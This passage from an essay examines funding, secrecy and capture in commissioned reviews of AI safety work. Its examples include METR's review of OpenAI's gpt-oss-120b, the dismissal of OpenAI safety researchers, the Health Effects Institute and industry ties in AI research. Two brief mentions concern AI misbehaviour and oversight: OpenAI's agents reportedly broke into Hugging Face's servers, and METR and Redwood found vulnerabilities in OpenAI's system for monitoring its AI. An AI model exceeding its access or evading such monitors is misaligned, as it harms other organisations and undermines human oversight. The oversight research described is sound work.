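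OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six of the contributing mathematicians had not known OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was funding the work, but not systematically, and it had not named the company. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was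 withholding the solutions to 53 of them so it could test models on questions whose answers OpenAI did not have.

There are reasonable arguments for withholding a funder's name for a while. A company may not want competitors to know what it plans to test, and contributors who don't know who the funder is can't try to please it. But the second argument supports withholding only the name. The mathematicians could have known that an AI company was paying and would see their problems, without knowing which company, and then decided whether to take part.

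The secrecy also hurt OpenAI. Its score might have been honest, but learning about the funding gave people a reason to doubt it, and OpenAI could not easily remove that doubt. A written promise not to train on the problems would have been better than a verbal one. Solutions that OpenAI had never seen were better still, because they let Epoch test the claim.

### Answering the recommendations

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and modify. Since nobody can recall such a model once it is released, OpenAI first tested whether someone could retrain it to be dangerous, and asked METR and other outsiders to review its methods.

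OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk and could be achieved within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported which ones it had adopted and why it had declined the others. According to METR, OpenAI's document on the model includes this list.

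| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to bring out the model's dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counted nine. The difference may come from METR's recommendation to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model's abilities count as high-risk, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks, but it did not reveal them.

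METR had to submit its account of this to OpenAI for approval, and it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. In discussing this recommendation, METR had compared the published research with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. That may be a general rule unrelated to the criticism, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Still, the edit removed evidence about the subject on which METR was least satisfied. A contract could avoid this by letting a reviewer describe any change between drafts that is relevant to a recommendation, without quoting the draft.

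A commissioner shouldn't have to adopt everything a reviewer suggests, since the reviewer doesn't bear the burden of doing so. A duty to answer the suggestions is much less of a burden and still useful. OpenAI's answers let METR compare its own count with OpenAI's, and let readers see which request remained open. But the share of recommendations that a company adopts is a poor measure of its openness. The 14-day limit ruled out suggestions that required a lot of work before METR could make them, and a company can always raise its adoption rate by narrowing the scope.

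The reviewer should also be able to check whether a repair worked. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that METR found vulnerabilities in a past version of the system. OpenAI told METR it had patched the ones that affected the system in use, and METR said it had not evaluated that claim. A few days of paid follow-up work would let a reviewer check such a claim.

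### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers rely on employees to explain what the documents leave out, so the rules for those employees matter as much as the contract. Such rules were one factor in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which *The Wall Street Journal* first reported on 1 October 2026.

Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns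 or speaking out".

The researchers gave a different account in a public letter and separate posts. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal in speech rather than in writing, and that it was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material outside the company.

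OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR. On 22 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the messaging app Signal to talk to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

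The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and it may be unable to without revealing it. A company that gives outsiders unusual access has a legitimate interest in knowing what its staff tell them, and disappearing messages make that impossible to check. But even if OpenAI's decision was justified, employees who see a METR contact lose his job, by his account over how he talked to METR, may become less frank with reviewers, who would then learn less under the same contract.

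A written protocol would protect both sides. It could name the employees who may talk to the reviewer, the channels they should use and the subjects they must avoid. It could also bar punishment for honest answers given within those rules, and appoint someone outside the employee's chain of command to settle doubtful cases. But formal channels discourage casual conversations, in which a reviewer often learns what to ask about. A reviewer could keep a private channel for employees with serious concerns, as METR did when it contacted Anthropic's volunteers directly.

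The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit reviewers' access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which all study or test AI systems, to place assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for discussions with employees, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work on site, examine OpenAI's internal tests and publish their assessment.

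The assessors' level of access is less settled. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee level" access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI is running it voluntarily.

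### The Health Effects Institute

In all these cases the company under review agreed to the terms and could refuse the next review. In American air pollution research, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), founded in 1980, was designed to avoid this problem. It gets about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from companies that make vehicles and engines. The EPA and the companies usually want different answers, since evidence of harm supports regulation that the companies have to pay for.

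HEI's board is independent of both. One committee chooses which research to fund, and a second committee, which has no part in that choice, reviews the results and publishes its commentary alongside them. HEI publishes the research it funds whether or not the results suit a sponsor, and takes no position on what the regulations should be.

Its best-known test concerned the Six Cities study, in which Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate, adjusted for smoking and other differences, was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied heavily on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it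 refused and asked HEI to organize an independent reanalysis.

HEI appointed an expert panel, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa after an open competition. The team got the original data for both studies under confidentiality agreements. It first checked samples of the records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the calculations. It then analysed the data in many other ways to see whether the results held.

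HEI published the reanalysis in 2000. The team found some errors in the Six Cities data, including a programming mistake that had cut short the follow-up of some participants, but correcting them only raised the excess death rate from 26% to 28%. The team also found that the risk from pollution appeared to be higher for people with less education and that, in the larger study, sulphur dioxide was also associated with higher death rates. The original researchers had not emphasized either finding.

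The reanalysis was credible because carmakers had helped to pay for it and would have benefited if it had failed to confirm the original findings. It still didn't satisfy everyone, and in 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for the underlying data. People who distrust an institution may also distrust its intermediary. The only complete answer is to release the data, but the promise to the participants ruled that out.

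### What an equivalent for AI would need

An AI version of HEI could collect money from the government and from AI developers, with each company's share set by its revenue. A company would then pay the same amount whether or not the last report was favorable to it. But joint funding works best when the funders want different things. If a government and its AI companies both want rapid progress, they might push the institute in the same direction, and it would need a third source of money, such as insurers or foreign governments. It would also need reserves, because losing either main funder could cripple it.

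Access would be harder to arrange than it was for HEI. Harvard held the data and wanted the reanalysis, whereas an AI company may not want anyone to examine the evidence it holds about its own models. The institute would therefore need a legal right of access or a long-term contract that a company couldn't cancel after a bad report. The reanalysis also took about three years, by which time an AI model would be obsolete, so the institute would have to keep permanent staff who already knew the companies' systems. Because many qualified people have worked for those companies or hope to, it would also need rules on how soon staff could move between the companies and the institute.

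Companies' own governance bodies can't be relied on to demand outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can request an external review of its risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and says that if he were in its position, he would request one next time.

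Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Developers covered by the law won't be able to opt out of these audits the way they can opt out of METR's reviews. Because the audits are annual, auditors can also check what a company did about the previous year's findings.

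An annual audit requirement provides only part of what HEI has. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, an auditor that wants next year's contract will have the same reason to be lenient as any other commissioned reviewer. The state could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors or by making developers change them every few years. The value of the audits will also depend on what auditors are asked to assess. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy can truthfully pass a company whose policy is weak. Examining whether the policy is adequate as well takes much more access and expertise, and will more often lead to conclusions that the company disputes.

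## How to tell scrutiny from captured endorsement

A contract can stop a commissioner from rewriting or suppressing a report, but some influences on the reviewer exist before anyone signs. A reviewer may have taken up the subject because they found it promising, may be friends with the commissioner's staff, and may hope to work in the field for decades. These things can influence a reviewer who was never bribed and who sincerely denies having felt any pressure.

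### Capture without bribery

The simplest mechanism of capture is selection. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can fund scientists from a varied pool whose views and methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. The funded scientists publish more and win promotion, so their views spread even though nobody has changed their mind.

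A panel can be skewed even when the commissioner doesn't choose reviewers for their views, because experts who are sympathetic to an idea may be more willing to review it. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 philosophers think AI could cause a catastrophe. If one in ten of those 200 would agree to spend a month reviewing an argument about it, but only one in a hundred of the other 800 would, there would be 20 sympathetic volunteers and 8 unsympathetic ones. A panel picked from them at random would be about 71% sympathetic on average, even though only 20% of the philosophers are.

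The hope of later grants can affect both who reviews an idea and what they write. If one funder pays for most of the jobs in a field, reviewers have a reason to please it in the hope of more work, and they can do so just by leaving out an awkward paragraph. Sharing a social circle with an idea's supporters has a similar effect, because the reviewer hears an answer to every objection but seldom meets the people who thought the idea too silly to discuss.

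The hardest influence to notice is the commissioner's framing, because it affects what the reviewer counts as a result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta, whose researchers used a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.1) when they measured Facebook's benefits for well-being. A later collaboration on the 2020 US election found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with p = 0.015. After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the researchers got 0.076 and judged the result not significant. The correction was good practice, but the result would still have passed the threshold used for the benefits. The 1967 sugar review also applied uneven standards of evidence.

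Each of these influences needs its own remedy. Paying reviewers a fixed fee, with no prospect of more work, removes the hope of later grants. It doesn't correct for how reviewers were selected, because those chosen for their opinions would write the same report unpaid.

### What a dozen similar reviewers are worth

Hiring more reviewers, a common response to worries about bias, helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Reviewers who have all read the same papers and trust the same people may share some errors. Averaging their estimates cancels out much of their individual error but none of the error they share.

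Let *r* be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, and let a single reviewer's error have a variance of 1. The average of *n* reviewers then has an error variance of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. The average of *k* independent reviewers has a variance of 1/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For twelve reviewers at *r* = 0.5, this is 12/6.5, or about 1.8.

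| Reviewers hired | Worth at *r* = 0 | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.3 | Worth at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between reviewers' errors is *r*, a panel of any size is no more reliable than 1/*r* independent reviewers. At *r* = 0.5, a hundred reviewers from the same circle are slightly less reliable than two independent ones.

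Adding a thirteenth such reviewer to a panel of twelve raises the panel's worth only from 1.85 to 1.86. Adding a fully independent outsider instead could raise it to 2.85, but only if the commissioner gives that person's opinion about 35% of the total weight. In a simple average, the outsider would get only one-thirteenth of the weight, and the panel would be worth about 2.1.

Nobody can calculate *r* for a real panel without scoring its members on many questions with known answers. Disagreement doesn't prove that reviewers are independent. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely, which shows that at least some of them made large errors of their own, but a mistake they all shared would not show up as disagreement. So readers have to guess at *r* from who trained the reviewers, who pays them and whom they talk to.

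### The reception of Cremer and Kemp's paper

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), the best-known complaint of capture in this field, came from two people inside it. They argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase harm. They mainly criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach, which measures the loss from a catastrophe by the technologically advanced future that humanity would miss. They thought this approach built disputed values into what looked like neutral analysis of risk. They wanted clearer definitions, a wider range of researchers and more democratic control over policy.

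Carla Zoe Cremer described the reception of the paper she wrote with Luke Kemp in a post published alongside it, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom the pair had sought out as likely sceptics. She wrote that some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. Others agreed with the criticism but asked her not to name them. By her account, the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism.

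Several people with influence over funding replied under the post. Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, said he was sorry and offered to help fund in-depth criticism. A grantmaker named Nick wrote that such a paper "wouldn't count as a black mark" in his decisions. A commenter from Open Philanthropy said that whoever gave the warning about funders had not spoken for the organization.

Both accounts can be true. Cremer didn't say that any funder had threatened her, and she admitted she didn't know whether the scholars' fears were justified. But a funder can suppress criticism without wanting to, if people believe it would mind. Paying critics is better evidence that a funder welcomes criticism than public reassurance, which takes little effort. Effective altruists did pay critics through a contest they launched about six months later, though its judges tended to prefer criticism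 they could act on.

The reviewers may also have disliked the paper because of its faults. One commenter thought it covered too much and often asserted a case without arguing it. For example, the paper questioned the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones without answering the obvious arguments for it. Another complained that the paper treated Nick Bostrom's discussion of mass surveillance as a proposal, when Bostrom had said only that surveillance might be necessary if a certain hypothesis about technology were true. Cremer replied that she and Kemp were listing open questions, and that what mattered was how Bostrom's readers, including policymakers, would interpret his work.

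If the objections were sound, the pattern Cremer noticed could arise because people who identify with effective altruism are more likely to know the arguments the paper left out. But they are also more likely to depend on the movement for funding and friendships, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether it reflects expertise or capture. A commissioner could separate the two by asking reviewers who know the arguments equally well but have different sources of income.

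Readers later learned that Emile Torres, a prominent opponent of the movement, had co-written an early draft, and one called the omission deceptive. Cremer answered that she and Kemp had stopped working with Torres over content and tone, and that the reviewers she described had seen a very different paper and didn't know about the earlier collaboration. If so, hostility to Torres can't explain their reactions. But critics, like commissioners, are easier to trust when they disclose such ties at the start.

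Cremer also reported that people in the movement had been kind to her since publication. Her account fits the funders' assurances better than the scholars' warnings, but it is not evidence about people who were too frightened to publish. A pseudonymous commenter wrote that open disagreement would probably end their chances of a job or grant in the movement.

### Few funders

Such fears are more plausible when there are few funders. In *Rethink Priorities 2023 summary 2024 strategy and funding*, the research group Rethink Priorities named Open Philanthropy as its largest funder and set targets for raising money elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller alternative for people working on AI risk, has since decided to close. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about $2.8 million of its remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects,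 and about $0.9 million to a new fund for AI safety.

More funders would help only if they made up their own minds. A commenter on Cremer's post pointed out that if funders were numerous and didn't defer to one another, repeated rejection would be fairly good evidence that someone's work was poor. When funders share advisers, five rejections may contain little more information than one, by the same formula that applies to reviewers.

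Funders can't ignore quality for the sake of diversity, since a critic may be turned down for doing bad work. The same commenter admitted that it would still be hard to tell bad work from work one merely disagrees with, however many funders there were. A funder could set aside a small budget for criticism and let people outside its circle decide how to spend it.

### Industry money in AI research

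Academics outside effective altruism may still have ties to technology companies, which fund much of the research on AI. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared these companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for evidence of money from 14 large technology companies. Many professors did not publish enough information to classify, so the table gives each share both for professors with known records and for all professors, counting the unknown ones as having no tie.

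| Professors | Direct funding, known records | Direct funding, all | Any financial tie, known records | Any financial tie, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
| Working on AI | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| Published on AI ethics | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

The 97% figure comes from 32 of 33 professors and includes anyone who ever had an internship or student fellowship with one of the companies. Among those with known records, the ethics researchers were no more likely than other AI researchers to have received direct funding. The companies may have been funding AI research in general rather than targeting potential critics. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the influence was intentional, but they argue that repeated friendly contact with a company's way of thinking can shape a researcher's views anyway.

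Counting only funding for a particular paper gives a much smaller number than the 97%, which counts ties over a whole career. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) looked for companies in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It found industry funding for about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. This is a minimum, since authors don't always acknowledge funders and the database lacked NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

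About 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funders and 2% of those with none. Companies can afford more computing power and may pick the best researchers, so the gap doesn't show that their money distorted anything. But a commissioner who looks for reviewers among the most-cited researchers will tend to find people with industry funding.

Disclosure is a weak safeguard, at least in the neighbouring field of social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent funding from, collaboration with or employment by Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. It found a tie for 49% of the articles. The article itself revealed a tie in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing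 interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered.

The 49% sounds worse than it is, because an article counts if even one of its authors had a tie. Only 21% of the authors had one, but an article by three of them picked at random would have a 51% chance of including at least one author with a tie. The concentration of ties is more worrying. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors who wrote six or more of these articles almost always had a tie.

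Editors and reviewers had ties too. Academic editors with recent industry links handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor, and about 30% of the reviewers who agreed to be named had such links. The published articles disclosed none of these links. A commissioner who sends a report to a journal for an independent check might therefore get reviewers who depend on the same companies as the authors.

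The ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies may prefer to fund work that puts responsibility on users, or they may share more data on some subjects than on others. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar tilt in AI, where corporate research concentrates more on alignment and testing models before release than on problems such as bias in systems already in use. For an organization worried about AI catastrophe, industry money may therefore favour its subject while steering people away from rival accounts of what is dangerous.

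All these studies measure how many researchers have ties, not whether the ties changed their conclusions. The Cochrane team was able to compare sponsored and independent trials of similar products. Nobody has made an equivalent comparison for AI safety, and it would be difficult to find enough researchers without ties.

### A critic on the funder's payroll

The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford is the best evidence that money from interested funders can support real criticism. It studied how to do the most good, including by protecting humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to it between 2018 and October 2023, totaling about $17.6 million. The 2021 grant was part of Open Philanthropy's effort to expand research on the long-term future, and Nick Beckstead, who had led the review of MIRI, investigated the grant. The social ties were also close. Effective Ventures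 Foundation (UK), an effective altruism charity, shared office space with the institute and had sometimes given it grants, according to the charity's *Trustees' Report* (2024).

David Thorstad, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, worked at the institute from 2020 to 2023. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) disputes the idea that AI systems able to improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Many arguments for worrying about AI have relied on some version of this idea. Thorstad argued that it depends on implausible assumptions about growth, and that the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom do not defend it successfully.

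As a simplified example, suppose each doubling of an AI's intelligence also doubles the speed of its research. If every doubling requires the same amount of research, each takes half as long as the one before, and a first doubling of one year leads to unlimited intelligence within two years. If each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, they keep arriving once a year. If each requires three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27 months. Self-improvement therefore leads to an explosion only if better ideas don't become too much harder to find.

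Thorstad's argument may turn out to be wrong, and AI has advanced very quickly since 2022. But the relevant evidence about capture is that the Global Priorities Institute published the argument as a working paper, and that Open Philanthropy gave the institute another $5.6 million the following year. The institute also lists his papers disputing the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, criticizing common errors in calculating that value, and arguing that longtermism has a narrow scope. While still employed there, he started a blog to discuss what he disliked about effective altruism, as he explained in *Blog update*.

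The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its published history gives no reason, and there is no sign that its critics caused the closure. The critics did well while it was open. Thorstad became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University in August 2023 and, according to his CV, kept an affiliation with the institute. He was still criticizing the movement in 2026. When the institute's director resigned, it chose Adam Bales, who had rejected all three premises of the exploitation argument, as acting director.

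A funder can also benefit from a visible critic. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report that Google invited a "token Google critic" to a conference it had planned, to make the event look balanced. Thorstad doesn't fit that role well, since he wrote several long papers, some of them published in leading philosophy journals. But he had an advantage many critics lack, because his next job depended on philosophers, not effective altruists. Doubting a singularity was the safe opinion in his profession. Thorstad has written that almost all of his readers are even less confident than he is in many of the claims he criticizes.

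The institute's example is therefore evidence that a funder with a stake in the outcome can pay for serious criticism when a university employs the critic and the critic's career depends on people other than the funder. It is much weaker evidence about staff at a small nonprofit that must get its next grant from the same funder, and the people Cremer described are closer to that position.

### Standing without evidence: the 2015 letter and grants

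Many organizations want respected people to take an idea seriously. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, achieved this for AI safety. In January it held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about the technology. It also published an open letter calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, which many leading AI researchers signed. On 15 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge announced that Elon Musk had given $10 million for a grants programme (CSER, 2015).

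Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute announced about $7 million for 37 of them, or roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 so that the panel could fund every proposal it considered among the strongest. It described the programme as the first explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Malay Mail (2015) that earlier investments had all aimed to make AI more intelligent.

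The grants considerably raised the subject's academic standing. MIRI, which Karnofsky had criticized three years earlier for its lack of impressive endorsements, now had a project on the same list as teams from Berkeley, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon. A young researcher could point to a competitive grant instead of explaining why a fringe subject deserved attention. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that two recipients, the computer scientists Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich, had joined Tegmark on national radio to discuss the programme.

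None of this is much evidence that advanced AI threatens humanity. The letter asked for AI to be robust and beneficial, which almost everyone wants, so even someone who expected no catastrophe could sign it. The grants also covered subjects that matter whether or not superintelligence is possible, such as jobs, autonomous weapons and, in Veloso's project, getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Academics also apply for money when somebody offers it. If 300 teams would have applied whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio of their applying is 1.

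The projects the institute highlighted were meant to make AI safer or manage its effects, and none was designed to test whether the central worry was justified. This was reasonable for a programme meant to start a field, but it would be a mistake to cite the grants as proof that academics had examined the danger.

Spending money to gain standing also gave the organizers a reason to be positive about each other. Open Philanthropy noted that the institute was both its partner and seeking its money. It had also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's figures implied. It reported that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out, possibly because of small budgets and a rushed process, and that this may have left deep learning under-represented. If so, the programme underfunded work on the technology that went on to dominate AI.

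The letter and grants did get people who had ignored the subject to work on it, which is what makes legitimacy worth paying for. Receiving a grant isn't evidence about the danger, though the arguments and experiments these people later produced can be.

### A test for commissioned reviews

A reader can check a favourable review with five questions:

1. Could someone have predicted the verdict from the reviewers' names?
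2. Did the reviewers examine the claim that the commissioner now wants people to believe, and hold it to the same standard as its rivals?
3. What would a harsh verdict have cost the reviewers in money, work or friendships?
4. Would the public have seen a harsh report?
5. Did the reviewers find a serious fault that the commissioner had not already admitted?

Whether a harsh report would have been published deserves the most weight. If nobody would have seen one, a favourable report is weak evidence, however honest its author was. The number of reviewers the commissioner approached matters for the same reason, and Open Philanthropy never disclosed how many it approached for the single review behind MIRI's 2017 grant.

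A funding statement usually covers only part of the test. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, discloses that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for it and reviewed its design, but says the bank did not influence the data, the analysis or the reporting. That is more candid than many such statements. But a study's design can decide its result, so a careful reader would still want to know what the bank suggested and whether the researchers changed anything.

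The test for captured endorsement should give the right answer in a case where historians have seen the private papers, such as the sugar industry's 1967 review. It can then help with a less obvious case, Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI.

| Question | Sugar review, 1967 | MIRI review, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the names? | Yes. Fredrick Stare already blamed fat and advised the industry | Partly. The advisers had chosen other kinds of safety research, but nobody expected the praise for the theorem-proving paper |
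| Right claim, same standard? | No. The authors were harder on the evidence against sugar than on the evidence against fat | Mostly. Different people judged technical quality and usefulness for safety |
| Cost of a harsh verdict? | Possibly the industry's future support | Little. The reviewers did not depend on MIRI, and the published reviews were anonymous |
| Would a harsh report have appeared? | Doubtful, and readers did not know who was paying | Yes. Open Philanthropy published several |
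| New and serious fault? | None that hurt the sponsor | Yes. One reviewer found errors in the online-learning proofs |

The sugar review fails on every question. A reader in 1967 could have spotted some of the problems without the private papers by looking up Stare's earlier opinions.

The MIRI review does well as scrutiny, and its praise should be taken seriously. Its weakness is that the four advisers on its panel were recent co-authors. If their errors correlated at 0.5, the four were equivalent to 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent advisers. Their shared doubt about whether MIRI's research would make AI safer should therefore count as the opinion of one or two people.
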